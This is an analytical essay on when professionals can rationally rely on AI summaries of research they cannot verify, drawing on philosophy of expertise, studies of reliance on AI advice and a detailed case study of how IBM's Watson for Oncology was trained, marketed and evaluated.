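# How professionals decide when to trust AI summaries of research they cannot check

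## What it means to rely on a summary one cannot check

Doctors, researchers and other professionals now ask AI systems what a body of research shows, often in fields where they could not judge the research themselves. Suppose a rheumatologist has a patient with heart failure and asks an AI what the trials show about a heart-failure drug in people over eighty. In under a minute, the AI answers that the drug reduces hospital admissions but probably does not reduce deaths, and that the one trial that found otherwise enrolled too few old patients to be strong evidence. It cites twelve references. The rheumatologist has read plenty of trials, but none of these, and has no time to read them now because the patient is waiting in the next room.

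This is a literature-scale claim, a statement about what a body of research shows as a whole, so no single paper can confirm it. Anyone who accepts it also accepts that the twelve papers exist, that they report what the AI attributes to them, that no important study is missing, and that the AI has weighed the conflicting findings properly.

The four differ greatly in how much work they take to check. Anyone can find out whether a paper exists by typing its title into a search engine, without medical knowledge. Checking that it reports what the summary attributes to it means opening the paper and knowing how to read a trial, including how to tell which outcome the investigators named in advance and whether "over eighty" describes the patients or a subgroup picked out afterwards. The rheumatologist can do this, but twelve papers would probably take an afternoon.

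A summary gives no sign that a study is missing. To find a missing study, somebody has to run the search again with the right terms, in several databases and in trial registries, which include unpublished trials. That is a large part of a systematic review, the formal method for finding and combining all the studies on a question, which usually takes a team months. Weighing the findings can take much less time, but only for someone who knows the field. A heart-failure specialist may quickly see that the trial with the conflicting result used a dose nobody prescribes, which a rheumatologist could miss even after days of studying the paper.

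A maze example in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) helps explain why references only partly help a reader check a summary. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can confirm the claim by following the line, without solving the maze. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a line to one exit settles almost nothing, because the reader would need the shortest path to all three. (Fok and Weld offer this second case as a conjecture, not an experimental result.) A list of references is like the line to one exit, because it lets a reader inspect the research the AI included but doesn't show what other research exists.

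It also matters that the rheumatologist is not a layperson. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, call it "professional domain drift" when professionals rely on AI reasoning they cannot evaluate in neighbouring fields. They expect the most trouble where a person knows enough to feel comfortable but too little to catch errors. That seems right, but their pilot tested how language models behave when given a profile of the user's expertise, and did not measure human decisions.

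### Hardwig on rational dependence

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI summaries existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can be rational because B can have good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. This can hold even if B has not done the research, could not do it, and does not understand A's evidence. If these limits made B's belief irrational, Hardwig argued, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

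Suppose a rheumatologist believes that a heart-failure drug works because a good cardiologist believes it. The rheumatologist's reasons are indirect evidence, meaning evidence about the source of a claim rather than the claim itself. The cardiologist's belief does not strengthen the case for the drug, and a chain of such appeals has to end with a person who holds the actual evidence. Adopting an answer because of its source, without judging the grounds for it, is deference.

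Hardwig argued that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself," a conclusion many people dislike. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so the layperson has to let the expert settle it. Hardwig allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to peers, because peers can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias.

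Experts also rely on each other for claims they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years just collecting the data, and many of the people listed as authors on such an article could not say how a given number in it was produced. So the rheumatologist's dependence on others is not in itself a problem.

Hardwig shows that deferring to an expert can be rational if there is good reason to think the expert has done the inquiry. By "expert" he meant somebody who has carried out sustained, relevant inquiry, whether or not they turn out to be right. He leaves open whether a particular source meets that condition. A cardiologist's training and career are good reason to think so, but it is much less clear what would be for an AI. An AI could produce a fluent paragraph by searching through forty trials or by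 reading two abstracts and making a plausible guess, and the results may look the same.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of lay reliance as "blind" and asked how a novice with no usable opinions of their own in a field could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five things a novice can go by: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track record. Researchers in scalable oversight, who look for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, face a question closely related to Goldman's.

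A novice usually cannot judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from how experts argue with each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages an answer, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman was wary of treating quickness and smoothness as signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both regardless of what they know. Language models write smoothly by default, so their smoothness is very weak evidence of expertise.

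An AI can also explain its answer, but in experiments explanations have seldom clearly helped people make better decisions. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks in which people saw an AI's explanations while making decisions. The explanations let people verify the answer in only five tasks, and only in those five did they clearly help the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

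Agreement is the easiest evidence to collect from AI systems. The rheumatologist can put the same question to three of them in a few minutes. Goldman's warning about a guru with slavish followers applies here. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence for the guru's opinion, however many of them repeat it.

He showed this with Bayes' rule, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an AI affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who starts at 50% confidence in a claim should move to 80% when the AI affirms it. If a second AI of the same quality makes its mistakes independently and also affirms the claim, confidence should rise to 94%. If the second AI merely repeats the first, confidence should stay at 80%. Between these two cases, the second AI's agreement should raise confidence only if it is more likely to agree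 when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For example, if it agrees with 90% of the first AI's true affirmations and 60% of its false ones, confidence should rise to 86%.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Whichever of them is right, the rheumatologist still has to ask whether there is any reason to think the second AI would have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman pointed out that two experts who never influence each other often share a third influence. Similarly, two AI systems that draw on the same well-known review article would both inherit its omissions.

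Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, in which established doctors certify that a graduate has mastered the methods and facts they regard as basic. An AI's nearest equivalents are its scores on medical exams and endorsements from hospitals or journals. The exam scores are weaker evidence for an AI than for a human doctor, because an AI can pass without anything like the doctor's years of supervised practice, which the exam doesn't test.

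Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. For an AI, one can ask who owns it and who pays when a doctor uses it. But even a perfectly faithful summary of such a literature will reproduce its bias, whoever owns the AI.

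The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. Novices would seem unable to judge whether an expert's past answers were right, but Goldman argued that a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who does not understand engines can see that a repaired car runs again.

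The truth of claims about a whole research literature seldom becomes clear in this way. A patient doing well on the drug is almost no evidence that the AI described the trials correctly, because patients do well for many reasons. The rheumatologist could test the AI on rheumatology and hope that it is as reliable on cardiology. It would be better for a cardiologist to grade a batch of its answers about heart failure. But someone has to do that work, and once the company replaces the model, the grades apply only to the old one.

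The rheumatologist is also worse off than Goldman's novice because there is only a single answer and nobody arguing against it. Much of the evidence Goldman describes comes from comparing two experts who disagree. Even with two experts, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) expresses doubt that a novice who tries to assess them will reliably end up with a better justified judgment, though it grants that trying to settle the issue oneself is even less promising.

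### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contains most of the terms that psychologists who study automation use for these situations. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the AI's answer. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when fully understanding the system is impractical, as it is for the rheumatologist.

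A person can still rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. A survey in which doctors report trusting an AI is therefore weak evidence of how they use its answers.

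Trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right on the kind of question being asked. A doctor who is 80% confident in each of a set of answers is well calibrated if 80% of them are right, even if the doctor has no idea which ones are wrong. The kind of question matters because an AI might do very well on drugs tested in thirty large trials and badly on drugs tested in three small ones. A single level of trust would then be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

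Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting answers that are right. Automation bias, a narrower term than overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. If the rheumatologist sees the patient's blood tests worsen on the drug but continues it because the summary mentioned no such effect, that is automation bias. If the summary is wrong but the rheumatologist has no reason to doubt it, accepting it is overreliance but not automation bias.

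### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately by recording a person's first answer to each question, the AI's advice, and the person's final answer. They use these to calculate two shares. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the AI was wrong.

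Suppose the rheumatologist answers 100 yes-or-no questions about rheumatology and gets 60 right. They then see the advice of an AI that is right on 80 and may revise their answers. These numbers are invented.

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | What the rheumatologist does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18 | 18 |
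| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Both measures exclude the sixty questions on which the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, one cannot infer reliance in those cases. The rheumatologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 13 of the 20 questions it got wrong, but had already given that answer on ten of them before seeing the advice. Counting those ten would make overreliance look heavier than it was.

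The final score is 75, better than the rheumatologist's 60 and worse than the AI's 80. The general formula is 50 + 30*a* + 10*b*, where *a* is relative AI reliance and *b* is relative self-reliance. Someone who copied every AI answer would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and would score 80. To beat 80 while keeping 7 of the 10, the rheumatologist would have to correct at least 24 of the 30 mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either alone.

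In one experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance barely changed.

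Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The other figure makes that doubtful, because participants who corrected 30% of their mistakes kept the other 70%. They therefore stuck with their first answer about 70% of the time when the AI was right and about 72% of the time when it was wrong, roughly as one would expect from people who could not tell the difference and mostly preferred their own opinion. Their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, on a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

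Someone with no first answer is an extreme case of this. On heart failure, the rheumatologist has nothing to enter in the first column, so neither share can be calculated. If an experimenter insisted on guesses, about 50 of 100 would be right, and an AI that is right on 80 would typically contradict 40 wrong guesses and 10 right ones. It would make sense to drop every guess and follow the AI, for a score of 80. Relative self-reliance would then be zero, even though the ten right guesses given up were right only by luck. Keeping seven of those ten and correcting only 60% of the 40 wrong guesses would look more balanced but would score 71.

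This limits what existing experiments can show. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty asked participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, and twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew about.

Fok and Weld suggest a different standard, on which reliance is appropriate if one can expect the AI to do better than the person, whatever the outcome in a particular case. This suits someone who cannot check. If two loan applicants look identical on paper and the AI gives the same advice about both, it makes little sense to call relying on that advice appropriate for the one who repays and inappropriate for the one who defaults. But the standard is very easy to meet for the rheumatologist, since the AI only has to do better than a guess. It should be compared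 instead with a phone call to a cardiologist or with a clinical guideline. The expectation that the AI will do better also needs a basis, most likely the indirect evidence that Goldman described.

The simpler count, which compares how often a person accepts the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, also looks better here than it did in rheumatology. The objection there was that people may share the AI's answer because they already held it, which can't happen when they have no first answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which 208 crowd workers saw a claim and an AI's verdict on it, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The experimenter still has to know which verdicts are wrong. Warren and colleagues could take their claims from professional fact-checking sites, but for the heart-failure question somebody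 would first have to do the review.

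## Watson for Oncology: agreement with doctors as proof of knowledge

In the 2010s, hospitals considering buying IBM's Watson for Oncology could test it with less work than redoing a literature review. They entered the details of patients whose treatment their own cancer specialists had already chosen, and counted how often the system recommended the same treatment. Researchers call the share of matching recommendations concordance, and IBM used it to advertise the product.

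Watson began as the computer that beat Ken Jennings at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next day, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). In 2012 it made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, whose doctors would train a version of Watson to recommend cancer treatments. A few years later IBM began selling that version in Asia, although it had been trained on only a handful of cancers. By 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals as users (STAT, 2018, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*).

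### How the system chose a treatment

Doctors had reason to think that the system drew on far more research than they could read. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that by December 2015 the system had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, and was adding about 10,000 new articles a month. A recommendation from such a system looks like a claim that the research as a whole favours this treatment for a patient like this one.

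In 2017, the medical news site STAT found that a small group of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson for Oncology should recommend for each kind of patient. The report also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A separate literature search fetched studies to go with the recommendation.

At a hospital using the product, somebody typed in the patient's details and clicked the "Ask Watson" button. The system then listed treatments, with supporting papers, in three grades: green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". Green stood for the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred.

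The reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The group discussed what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon pointed out that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The radiation oncologist wondered whether a treatment without evidence should be green. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," he said, but they still had to choose colours. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, was open about the hospital's bias. He argued that where randomized trials are missing, vast experience is the next best thing.

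That is a fair argument for deferring to Memorial Sloan Kettering. But users would need to know they were deferring, and a green label looked the same whether it was based on twenty trials or three people's opinions.

An attached paper could make a recommendation look well supported even when the study did not apply to the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally used only when the cancer had spread there. The supporting study showed that taxanes work in patients whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Kang noticed the mismatch because he treats breast cancer, but the system could not show him why it had picked the drug.

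Many users misunderstood where the advice came from. A thoracic oncology director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients it was "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group thought the database showed how doctors around the world treat colon cancer and what had worked best. IBM did little to correct this. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its Watson Health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias from the New York training. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

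### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT published parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given inside IBM in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients whom the doctors and IBM's engineers had made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

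IBM had told customers something different. In February 2017, its website mentioned "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice president said Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients in 2014. IBM then decided that invented patients were better, because old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatment each patient received. This is a reasonable concern, since cancer guidelines can change within a week. But invented patients have no outcomes, so their cases can only teach a system which treatments its trainers prefer.

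The slides also mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's own specialists and its customers had found. In one, the system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received the advice. STAT found no mention in the documents of harm to patients. IBM said it had used customers' feedback to improve the product and had released 11 software updates in the previous year.

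Testing is meant to catch dangerous answers, so the bevacizumab case alone is little evidence about the care patients received. Customers' complaints are harder to explain this way. A doctor at Jupiter, which had bought the system partly for marketing, told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

Norden was also blunt about the evidence. One presentation described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden thought informed customers would want prospective evidence that the system improved care or saved money. But Norden warned that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best", because IBM was already selling the product around the world.

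### The Manipal study

A study at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, shows how a high rate of agreement can arise. Manipal has a tumor board of 12 to 15 specialists who decide on treatments together. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda, Norden and colleagues (2018) took 638 breast cancer cases that the board had considered between 2014 and 2016 and ran them through Watson in 2016. According to Healio (2016), the oncologists who entered the data did not know about the board's deliberations.

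A case counted as a match if the board's treatment was among Watson's green or orange options, even if it was not Watson's first choice. This rule is generous, because a system that graded every known treatment green or orange would match every doctor. Watson did grade some treatments red, so the Manipal figures are more meaningful than such a system's would be.

In 2016, the board carried out a blinded second review of the cases that didn't match, to allow for treatments and guidelines that had not existed when it first decided. This was sensible, because otherwise a 2014 decision would have been compared with 2016 advice. After the review, Watson's recommendations matched the board's in 93% of cases. An earlier report of the study, at a conference in December 2016, had put the figure at 90%, or 574 cases.

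Coverage of the conference also reported much lower agreement rates for some groups of patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* lists nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to other organs, 45% for those that had, 68% for triple-negative cancers (which lack the three usual drug targets) and 35% for cancers without HER2, one of those targets. HMP Global Learning Network reported that the researchers had expected the lower rates because complex cases involve more treatments and more factors to consider.

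These rates cannot be a breakdown of the 90%. The two groups cover every patient, since a cancer has either spread or not, and with 514 patients in one group and 124 in the other, 80% and 45% average out at about 73%. The likely explanation is in The Hospitalist, which reports 79% for the larger group as the rate of agreement with the board's *original* decisions. So Watson and the board probably agreed in about 73% of cases at first, and the second review raised this to 93% by removing about 127 of roughly 172 disagreements.

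The board reviewed only the cases that didn't match, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall. Perhaps the board had caught up with newer guidelines in those cases. If so, Watson's options were more current than the board's original decisions, and Watson deserves the credit. But if the board had also reviewed the 466 or so matches and moved away from Watson's options in 5% of them, there would have been about 23 fewer matches, and the final rate would have been about 89%.

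Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, report further objections from Enrico Coiera, who reviewed the study in 2018. He said the study left out many patients and did not adequately describe the system's inputs or outputs. He concluded that the 93% agreement holds when people at one hospital read that hospital's own cases and extract the data in exactly the form Watson needs.

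Somashekhar and colleagues also found that Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' less often in most older age groups than in patients under 45. Still, they suggested that the system might help "especially at centers where expert breast cancer resources are limited". Their study took place at a center with a full tumor board, so it could not test that suggestion.

### Rates at other hospitals

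Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tried the system on 31 virtual patients in 2017 and did not buy it. A doctor there told Tupasela and Di Nucci that the advice fully matched the oncologists' choices in a third of cases, was acceptable but not what they would have chosen in another third, and was "seriously flawed" in the rest. The Danish doctors blamed the system's reliance on American guidelines and American trials, some of which they thought too weak to use.

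Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied widely in Asia. IBM's 2017 blog post *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported 83% at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the rate was 73% for high-risk colon cancer but 49% for some gastric cancers. Gil's doctors published several comparisons of their own, including *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which covered 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer.

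*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea with 2,463 patients. It reports that the system matched the doctors in 1,473 of 1,807 cases, or 81.5%, when both green and orange options counted as agreement. (The paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522, which would be 84%.) When only green options counted, the rate was 52.7%, based on data from all nine studies. For gastric cancer, with only 107 patients, the rate was 58% counting green and orange options and 30% counting green only.

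Many of the disagreements had little to do with medical knowledge. One Chinese study of lung cancer reported that agreement was 65.8% but would have been 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of Western ones. South Korea's national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Other disagreements arose from the patient's condition. One man with lung cancer also had active tuberculosis, which his doctors treated first because they feared it would spread rapidly under the standard treatment Watson recommended.

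*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from July 2026, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which its rate of agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. A range that wide makes it hard to treat agreement as a measure of the system's quality. Agreement depends at least as much on whether the local doctors practise the way New York doctors do.

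### What a match can show

Suppose each case has one right treatment, a tumor board chooses it in 80 of 100 cases, and the system matches the board's choice in 93. How often the system is right depends on which of them is right in the seven cases where they differ.

| Out of 100 cases | Best case for the system | Worst case for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 73 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 20 |
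| Only the system right | 7 | 0 |
| Only the board right | 0 | 7 |
| **System right in total** | **87** | **73** |

The system's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 73% to 87%. If the board were right in only 60 cases, the system's accuracy would be between 53% and 67% at the same 93% agreement. A high match rate shows only that the system is about as accurate as the board, and a concordance study does not measure how accurate the board is.

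With the same numbers, a doctor on the board should be 80% confident in the board's choice before consulting Watson. In the 93 cases where Watson agrees, the board is right in between 73 (78%) and 80 (86%), so a match justifies at most six points of extra confidence, and possibly none. The board could be right in all seven of the other cases or in none of them, so a mismatch doesn't tell the doctor how confident to be.

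Tupasela and Di Nucci reach the same dilemma through four scenarios. If the doctors and the system agree, both may have chosen the best treatment, and the doctors learn nothing new, or both may have chosen a poor one, and the doctors feel falsely secure. If they disagree, either may be right. The system would be most useful when it is right and the doctors are wrong, but the doctors can benefit only if they are able to evaluate its suggestion. Tupasela and Di Nucci would rather follow patients' outcomes over many years, for example with the Nordic cancer registries, which cover whole populations.

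They also object that IBM did not disclose how the system weighted one study against another, or what changed between software versions. If STAT's account of the training is right, the New York doctors weighed the studies themselves, so the second complaint seems stronger to me than the first.

Low agreement can show more if one already trusts the doctors. Suppose the Copenhagen oncologists were right in 80 of 100 cases and the system matched them in 33. The oncologists could be wrong in at most 20 of the 67 cases where they differed, so the system would be wrong in at least 47. This assumes that each case has only one right treatment, but in the middle third of the Danish results, the system's advice was different from the doctors' and still acceptable. The calculation also depends on the doctors' accuracy, which the pilot did not measure.

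IBM defended concordance studies by arguing that agreement reassures people. The 2017 blog post, by a cancer doctor with the same job title as Norden, compared Watson to a trusted colleague whose opinion sometimes changes a plan and sometimes corroborates it, "boosting my confidence in the decision". *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) likewise said that agreement with experts "would be reassuring to clinicians". An oncologist at Jupiter described this effect. Watson had recommended a chemotherapy regimen the team had already chosen, and the attached articles made him more confident in it, though they told him nothing he didn't know.

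A second opinion can reasonably increase confidence, but by Goldman's point about independence, the gain should be small if the second source would probably have made the same mistake. American oncologists and Watson shared guidelines, journals and often teachers. In McNamara and colleagues' study, the one breast cancer specialist of the three who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's green option in 84% of cases, against 75% for the other two. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson mostly reproduced that hospital's habits.

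### Getting more out of the disagreements

In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, the Dutch researchers Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) proposed grading disagreements by how serious they are. They pointed out that recommending a treatment the patient shouldn't have is worse than leaving out a good one, but a simple count of matches treats the two alike.

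The researchers invented 190 patients based on the Dutch guideline for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. Wherever the guideline's advice depends on a fact about the patient or the tumour, they included patients for each possible answer. They entered each patient into Watson and into Oncoguide, a program that follows the Dutch guideline, and scored each possible treatment from −2 to +2 according to how closely the two programs agreed. Each patient's scores added up to a total between −12 and +12. A patient got a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline ruled out, and an orange flag if Watson only suggested considering it.

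Watson received a red flag for 69 patients (36%), an orange flag for 96 (51%) and no flag for 25. When the group repeated the comparison with the American guideline, Watson received no flags.

This is much more useful than a single percentage because it traces the disagreement to a known difference between two countries' guidelines, which Dutch oncologists can read and argue about. Keikes and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle who is right, and they left it to later work to have oncologists examine each disagreement and the papers Watson attached to it. The absence of flags against the American guideline is also some evidence in the system's favour, although Norden's slides reported departures from that guideline elsewhere. The decision about chemotherapy after surgery for early colon cancer is fairly standard, and the group chose it partly because the guideline is clear.

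Because the patients are invented, the percentages don't show how often Watson's advice would differ from the guideline in a real clinic. But inventing patients means that rare kinds get tested too, and doctors are most likely to want help with those. Keikes and colleagues also suggested regularly running a fixed set of test patients, so that doctors would find out if the advice for some group had changed.

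In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, an IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) went beyond measuring agreement. They formed 313 pairs, matching the treatment a clinician had given with a green option from Watson. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both treatments without knowing which was Watson's.

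The panel accepted both treatments in 53 of these pairs, neither in 28, only the clinician's in 47, and only Watson's in 19. When exactly one of the two was acceptable, it was the clinician's about 71% of the time, a figure that can't be calculated from the number of matches. Overall, the panel rejected Watson's option in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the clinician's in 47 (15%).

The comparison probably favours the clinicians somewhat, because "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice. But the researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed a common source of disagreement. They also counted the 166 identical pairs as acceptable without showing them to the panel. This may have been risky, because the panel rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it did review. In one, a case of rectal cancer, it found both treatments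 out of date.

UB Songdo Hospital in the capital of Mongolia had no oncologists to disagree with Watson, and its doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Scientific American. This figure came from Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. Chen saw Watson as bringing top-level expertise to patients whom generalists would otherwise have treated. Chen may well be right, since advice that specialists would reject a quarter of the time could still be much better than the judgment of a doctor with little cancer training. But nobody had compared the two, and the doctors at UB Songdo had no way of telling which suggestions specialists would have rejected.

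### What novices and experts did with the advice

McNamara and colleagues tested how Watson's advice changes doctors' decisions. They used the records of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer at a referral center in Hackensack, New Jersey. Three breast cancer specialists and ten "novices", oncologists who mainly treated other cancers, each read a selection of cases and chose a treatment. The doctors then saw Watson's options and chose again. The version they used also showed data from the company Cota on how doctors had treated similar patients and how long those patients had lived.

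| Group | Changed their choice | Chose a green or orange option before | Chose one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists (78 decisions) | 6.4% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other oncologists (339 decisions) | about 39% | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The specialists' decisions hardly changed, and they ended up agreeing with Watson on one fewer decision. The novices ended up agreeing with Watson much more. McNamara and colleagues describe this as an improvement in treatment decisions, but they judged decisions only by whether Watson graded them green or orange. A novice who switched from a good treatment to a bad one that Watson graded green would have counted as improved.

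Most of the changes were probably for the better. The specialists, working without Watson, chose green or orange options in about 88% of cases, so a novice who moved towards Watson was usually moving towards the specialists too. But after seeing the advice, the novices chose a red option only 4.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the specialists. The two groups did not see exactly the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect this pattern if novices followed the advice even where a specialist would have refused it.

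Seven of the 88 patients would have made a good test of this. For each of them, at least two specialists disagreed with Watson and did not change their minds after seeing its advice. Watson recommended chemotherapy for one of the seven, a 77-year-old with a small, early tumour, but two specialists chose hormone treatment. McNamara and colleagues don't report what the novices did with these seven patients. The study also had no independent judgment of which advice was wrong, so it can't distinguish appropriate reliance from overreliance. The randomized trials of wrong advice, including those on experience in radiology, were designed to make that distinction.

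The study also shows how easily a disagreement can count in the system's favour. For 19.3% of the patients, Watson graded red the treatment that doctors in Cota's database had most often given to similar women. McNamara and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors need decision support, whereas the Danish oncologists had blamed Watson for the same kind of disagreement. People from the cancer center, Cota and IBM Watson Health wrote the Hackensack study, so the product's makers helped to evaluate it. Norden, who had moved from IBM to Cota in August 2017, was a co-author.

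### How hospitals dropped the product

Low agreement put some hospitals off before they bought the system. Besides the one in Copenhagen, several South Korean hospitals lost interest after pilots in which the system agreed with their oncologists only about 40% of the time, Tupasela and Di Nucci report.

High agreement did not necessarily help. Bumrungrad adapted the system to local practice, adding the Japanese guidelines its doctors use for gastric cancer, and the doctors then saw little point in having their own guidance repeated to them. Chen summed up their reaction as "This treatment is our own treatment, we know that." A Dutch company helping IBM bring the product to hospitals in the Netherlands told STAT that it didn't care about concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking. In 2018 it judged that the product was not yet good enough.

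The best-known withdrawal was by MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which had been building a separate oncology adviser with Watson. It dropped the project in February 2017 after more than three years and $60 million, amid allegations of overspending and mismanagement. The project's leader said the team had struggled to get the computer to read medical records that contained abbreviations and errors, and never had data on enough patients to learn anything new.

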